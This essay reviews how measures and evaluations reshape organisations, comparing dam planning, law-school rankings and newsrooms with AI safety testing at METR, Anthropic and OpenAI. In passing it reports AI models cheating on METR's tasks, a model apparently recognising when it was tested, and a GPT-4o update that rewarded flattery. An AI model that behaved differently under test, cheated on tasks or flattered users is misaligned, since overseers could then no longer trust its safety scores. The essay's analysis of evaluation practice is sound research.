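*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments give AI evaluations unearned authority by talking about them as if they were standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something. Its authority comes from expert knowledge and from a process in which the groups it affects can take part and reach agreement. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then evaluate whether products meet it, but the paper argues that in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of that agreement.

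They see two harmful results. The first is that a company can choose the benchmarks that suit it, because there are many and little agreement about which to use. The second is that authority moves from people who know about a particular harm, such as specialists in civil rights or consumer protection, to people who know about AI. A company that publishes a test for bias, for example, can appear to be an expert on bias. The American government has encouraged the confusion. In 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although evaluations were to be central to its work.

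Defenders of evaluations can reply that real standards often fall short of this ideal too. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has had an outsized role in setting standards, that around the 1980s small groups of companies began to bypass wider discussion, and that powerful firms may push for complicated rules to keep out competitors. AILuminate does fairly well by comparison, since it has a written standard that defines the hazards and what counts as a bad answer, and its working group was open and decided by consensus. But an open invitation does not ensure that the people at risk have a say, because people whose employers pay for their time can probably attend far more easily than a patients' charity can.

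It is also reasonable to use imperfect tests while developing better ones. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping the industry's experts at the centre. His testimony may have served that purpose, but METR's three estimates suggest he was right that testing was immature.

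Abdu and Jacobs analyse how people talk about evaluations, but their essay does not show how often the language misleads officials. Illinois lawmakers, for example, did not adopt any company's benchmark as a standard, but they did make each company's own framework part of what its auditor checks. A successful audit could therefore lend authority to thresholds that nobody outside the company had agreed to.

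Abdu and Jacobs would keep evaluations but want standards to come first, with a role for experts in the relevant harms and for the people affected. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would by itself settle the political disputes. In METR's case, a public body could have decided beforehand whether the time horizon was meant to measure how much work a model can do within the rules or how capable it might be if it broke them. That decision requires no programming skill. METR's specialists would still have been needed to find the cheating, but they would not also have had to decide how to count it.

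## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody had decided how to count cheating, so METR's specialists had to. In most of the other cases, people such as the Bureau of Reclamation's analysts and the staff of U.S. News made similar choices, and these choices often mattered more than who ran the calculation afterwards. In the table, "not shown" means researchers did not study the point or could not settle it.

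| Case | Who made the measure | Which goal moved | Who gained control | What discussion it replaced | Was the change reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers | The Corps, later Congress and a federal council | An existing preference for dams and levees grew firmer | Whoever set the rules of calculation | Engineers' judgement and bargaining in Congress | No, though the Corps has admitted a bias |
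| Orme Dam | The Bureau of Reclamation's analysts | Attachment to one dam weakened | Analysts, over engineers | Engineers' judgement and lobbying | No, the Bureau kept the method |
| Law schools | A magazine | Scholarships moved from need to test scores | The magazine and admissions deans | Professors' judgement of applicants | Partly, through a new formula |
| Telecom sales | Data scientists | Posts moved away from customer relationships | Data scientists and management | Account managers' knowledge of customers | Not shown |
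| Dutch police | The algorithm's developers | Not shown | Intelligence officers | Not shown | Not shown |
| Two newsrooms | Software suppliers | Some Paris writers' choice of stories | Editors in New York | Editors' sense of what mattered | Not shown |
| Two hospitals | None: the scanner scored nobody | Not shown | Technologists, sooner at Suburban | Doctors' orders | Urban's early pattern, after a new rota |
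| Youth charities | Funders | Staff time moved to records and fixed follow-ups | Funders | Youth workers' judgement | No, but two organisations largely avoided it |
| City building department | Managers, using a supplier's software | An existing aim of fast, uniform service grew firmer | Supervisors | Conversations with applicants | Not shown |
| Machine-learning research | DARPA, later researchers and companies | Explanation and simplicity gave way to accuracy | DARPA, later companies with many chips | An inner circle's judgement, later peer review and theory | No, though single tests go out of use |
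| Ethics staff in technology companies | Company leaders | Ethics came second to revenue and usage | Product managers | Not shown | No |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Anthropic | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing | Executives | Not shown | Partly, through a looser schedule |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Frank answers gave way to users' approval | Managers, over testers | Testers' doubts | Yes, within days |

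### How the three claims hold up

The claim that measurement shifts goals has the most support, but only in a modest form. In law schools, the telecom company, the youth charities, machine-learning research and Anthropic's early testing, people moved money, posts or effort towards what was measured. There is much less evidence that they came to mistake the score for the aim. Deans and youth workers mostly kept their own view of what their work was for. At the Army Corps and the building department, the measure mainly strengthened an existing goal, and at Orme Dam it worked against goal displacement.

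The claim that control passes to technically skilled members is the weakest as usually stated. It fits four of the thirteen cases: the Bureau's analysts, the telecom company's data scientists, the Dutch intelligence officers and the hospital technologists. Elsewhere the gains went mostly to people with money or rank, such as funders, supervisors and executives. Even the data scientists depended on management's belief in them. Pachidi concludes from the telecom study that more data does not necessarily lead to more rational action, partly because people often use information symbolically. The cases better support a broader claim, that control tends to move to whoever decides what counts or what consequences the count has, and technical skill is only one way to get into that position.

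The evidence on deliberation is mixed. Professors on admissions committees lost a real say, and OpenAI's managers gave less weight to doubts that nobody had expressed as a score. But the Yavapai got a hearing they had never had through the Bureau's study, and Anthropic moved from fixed tests towards written arguments. A measure seems more likely to narrow the reasons that count than to end the arguing. Yu and colleagues fear this will happen in AI safety because it happened with fairness. Formal definitions of fairness often succeeded because they suited scholars, businesses, campaigners and the media, but they confined discussion to narrow technical terms and missed basic questions of justice. This is a reviewer's argument, not an observation of meetings, but ethics staff who had to express harm as lost revenue described much the same thing.

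### Five conditions that explain the variation

Five conditions explain much of the variation between the cases: how much depends on the score, how many measures there are, how few people have the skill to work with them, who may change or retire them, and whether the people affected can object in their own terms. This is an interpretation of the cases, and nobody has tested the conditions together. Even if each condition had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, so thirteen cases cannot show which condition matters most.

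People change their work more when a score affects their money or their jobs. Law schools could lose applicants and charities could lose the funding for their wages, so both reorganised around figures they disliked. Published AI safety scores rarely affected anybody's budget or promotion, and product teams often ignored them. The newsrooms fit this pattern less well. Clicks bring in advertising money for most American news websites, according to Stanford News, yet the New York writers were fairly unconcerned about them. This may be because the website's revenue was not the writers' own pay, though that would not explain why writers in Paris watched a number that their editors distrusted. A number can matter a great deal to someone even when no reward is attached to it. Christin reports in LSE's *Web analytics in the workplace* that web metrics had at least three sets of meanings, depending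 on the context and on who was using them.

Having several measures can reduce the influence of each one. Sauder and Espeland (2006) discussed the advantages of multiple rankings in *Strength in Numbers?*, and business schools seemed to benefit from them. The youth charities are the exception, because a charity with several funders has to satisfy all of them. More measures therefore help an organisation only if it can ignore some of them. That freedom is bad for everyone else, because the organisation will tend to publish the flattering ones.

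Skill seems to bring control only when the person making the decision cannot go ahead without it, as Hickson and colleagues' theory would predict. Scarce skill gave people influence at the telecom company and at Suburban hospital, while an easily replaced trainee gained nothing from running a funder's database. Many machine-learning engineers had rare skills but still depended on employers who could afford the chips. OpenAI's managers did not need the approval of the experts who tested the GPT-4o update, and overruled them.

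A measure binds an organisation less if the organisation can rewrite it. Congress bound the Army Corps by law, whereas Anthropic could revise its own policy. Law schools got a new formula only after Yale and others stopped supplying data. Orme Dam is a partial exception, because the Bureau's own analysts designed the procedure and it still did not favour the dam that the Bureau's engineers wanted. The Bureau was not a single party with one interest, since the engineers did not control the analysts, and the courts were also paying attention.

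People who did not design a measure sometimes have the power to end it. Branford and Kraft describe RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for hateful and toxic language, which relies on an automated scoring service called Perspective API. The service is about to close. Researchers who use the benchmark will need another scorer, and they may be unable to compare new results with old ones.

People also fare better when they can object in their own terms. The Yavapai could not express a broken promise as a weighted score, but they could march to the state capitol, where reporters and politicians immediately understood the point. The account managers never said openly what the models missed, and they lost their jobs. But speaking plainly is not enough. The law school deans could word their 2003 letter against the rankings as they liked, yet it changed very little. The 2022 boycott achieved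 more because the leading law schools had something the magazine wanted.

### Where AI companies stand on these conditions

Crossing a capability threshold may require expensive safeguards or delay a release, whereas results on most published safety benchmarks have much smaller consequences. Companies have many tests to choose from, although the argument over Anthropic's research threshold centred mostly on one number, twice the normal rate of progress. Few outsiders are skilled at building and interpreting these tests, but the skill is fairly common inside the companies.

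AI companies differ most from law schools in their power to change the measure. A law school that wanted a better rank had to change the school, or at least its figures, whereas an AI company close to an inconvenient threshold can change the threshold. The company is therefore less likely to change its work to suit the measure, and more likely to relax the measure when it becomes hard to meet. If the threshold were set by law and tested by outsiders, the company would be in a position closer to that of the law schools, with the same temptation to raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

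Users have almost no way to object in their own terms. They can press thumbs-down on an answer, but they cannot ask why a benchmark's list of hazards leaves out flattery. Branford and Kraft call this position epistemic powerlessness, because users make decisions based on evaluations they cannot meaningfully "contest, audit, or reinterpret". They add that researchers in the benchmark race have a milder version of the same problem, because they work within terms somebody else set, even though they are skilled and well regarded. Company employees are better placed than users, since they can argue about a test with the people who wrote it, though at Anthropic fewer of them now see the full evidence.

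### Why AI companies are not like the earlier cases

At the telecom company, data scientists clearly gained control at the expense of salespeople. Technical staff already hold much of the power in an AI company, so a new safety test may only move control from one technical group to another, for example from the engineers who built a model to evaluators who gain the right to delay its launch. Control may also go to executives, as it largely did under Anthropic's policy, or to outside testers such as METR.

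Control may also go to models that grade other models. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and had a language model grade all the responses. On a sample of 30 items, the grader agreed exactly with an expert 77 per cent of the time. Most disagreements arose because the expert saw meaning beyond the explicit wording. That is a serious weakness in a test that deliberately includes teenagers who only hint at what is wrong. The people who write the grader's instructions and decide how many of its answers an expert will check strongly influence which chatbot scores best.

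Human graders are not always much more independent than models. Branford and Kraft note that the workers who label data for AI companies depend on the income and follow strict criteria under close supervision, so their labels tend to reflect the client's views. Replacing them with a model may remove less independent judgement than one would expect. But a worker who has someone to report to can at least say that an instruction makes no sense.

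The comparison should also account for how organisations worked before they adopted standardised measures. Dam planners ignored the Yavapai for thirty years, DARPA relied on a small circle of researchers, and telecom salespeople kept their real figures from headquarters. Most AI companies had no open process for making safety decisions, so tests could not have displaced one. Safety metrics should therefore be compared with private decisions by a few people, and next to those, even a crude public score may give outsiders something to argue about.

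Safety tests have a further problem that the older measures did not, because a model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. In most of the other cases a score became misleading because people reacted to it, but a model's safety score could become misleading even if everyone at the company tried to measure it honestly.

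### What might help

Using several measures is the easiest remedy, but it works only if they make different errors. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If the second test misses whenever the first does, the figure stays at 20 per cent, and the company becomes more confident without detecting any more faults. OpenAI's four kinds of check on the GPT-4o update came close to this second case, since none of them tested for flattery.

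A second measure can also change how the first is interpreted. In Yu and colleagues' mental health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a good standard 12.5 per cent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts, so a buyer who saw only those rates would think the models equally safe. The researchers then added estimates of how many teenagers use each product and how badly the answers fell short, and put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. That multiple is only rough, because it relies on an assumed number of conversations per month and approximate figures for each product's reach. It still gives a company with a very popular chatbot a reason to set a lower limit on its failure rate than its rivals do.

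A veto based on qualitative judgement would help with faults that nobody has a test for yet. OpenAI promised something close to this after the GPT-4o update. Test results apparently helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so that case does not show that the promise works. Porter's warning about unchecked discretion also applies, since a tester with a veto could use it to favour a friend's project or settle a score. A short hold may be safer than a permanent veto. If testers felt uneasy about four updates in a year and delayed each by a week while they looked for the cause, the company would lose four weeks in total. That seems a fairly small delay for a product with hundreds of millions of users, although a company competing closely with its rivals may disagree.

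Public rules for revising tests would address companies' power to rewrite their own measures. For example, a company that changes a threshold could publish results under both the old and new versions, much as METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders would then see whether the change had turned a failure into a pass. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers record the exact versions of the model, instructions, grader and scoring rules, because even a small change in wording can alter a safety judgement. They also want designers to state what a test leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed clearly did so.

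AI companies could also borrow safety margins from engineering. If a company must act when a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and its specialists think the test may understate that ability by a fifth, it could act at 40 instead. Choosing the margin is difficult, as Anthropic found under its first policy. Publishing it would at least let outsiders see the company's guess, and the company would need to explain any later reduction.

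The remedy researchers recommend most warmly, letting affected people help design the measures, has the least evidence behind it. Yu and colleagues recommend it, and would use disagreement between groups about harm to learn whose values a test reflects. They concede that involving communities takes resources many researchers don't have, so requiring it could widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories.

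Branford and Kraft's more basic worry is that companies may invite people in without giving them any authority. They cite a warning that public red-teaming and voting sites such as Chatbot Arena are wrongly marketed as democratic. Participants give their opinions in a fixed format, and companies mostly use the results to improve their own products. Participants have little room to discuss what makes an answer good or to reject the question. This resembles the Yavapai's experience with the Bureau's procedure. Branford and Kraft would prefer community-led evaluations whose benefits go to the people who do the work, and they want regulators to provide places where people can contest a decision.

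That arrangement would suit some dangers better than others. Teenagers and their parents can say a great deal about how a chatbot should respond to distress, but they cannot usefully check a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, and publishing such a test in full could be dangerous. Specialists, however, have no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and a public body could decide that without seeing the test questions.

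None of these remedies has had a proper trial in an AI company. In the older cases, the law that made the Bureau of Reclamation compare alternatives to Orme Dam had the clearest effect. A similar rule for AI would require a company to set out the case for a delay or a limited release next to the case for a full launch, and would not need a new metric.

### Why failures are easier to find

Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a measure that went wrong than about one that worked. Pachidi and colleagues call the outcome at the telecom company surprising. An article about a sales department that adopted a model, found it fairly useful and kept its account managers would have been less interesting and might not have been written.

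Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt a standard measure and it does serious damage in 100 of them. If researchers study one in five of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes, they will publish 20 accounts of failure and 9 of success. Someone who read all 29 would conclude that such measures do serious damage about 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The thirteen cases are therefore much better evidence of how a measure can change an organisation than of how often it does.

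The same studies include successes that would not have made the news, such as the youth organisation that tracked homeless children's attendance and the building inspectors who found a use for their new records. Successes are even harder to see in AI companies' release decisions, since a test that catches a fault early may leave no public trace. Secrecy can also hide failures, because a company that ignored a tester's warning and was lucky would have no reason to tell anyone.
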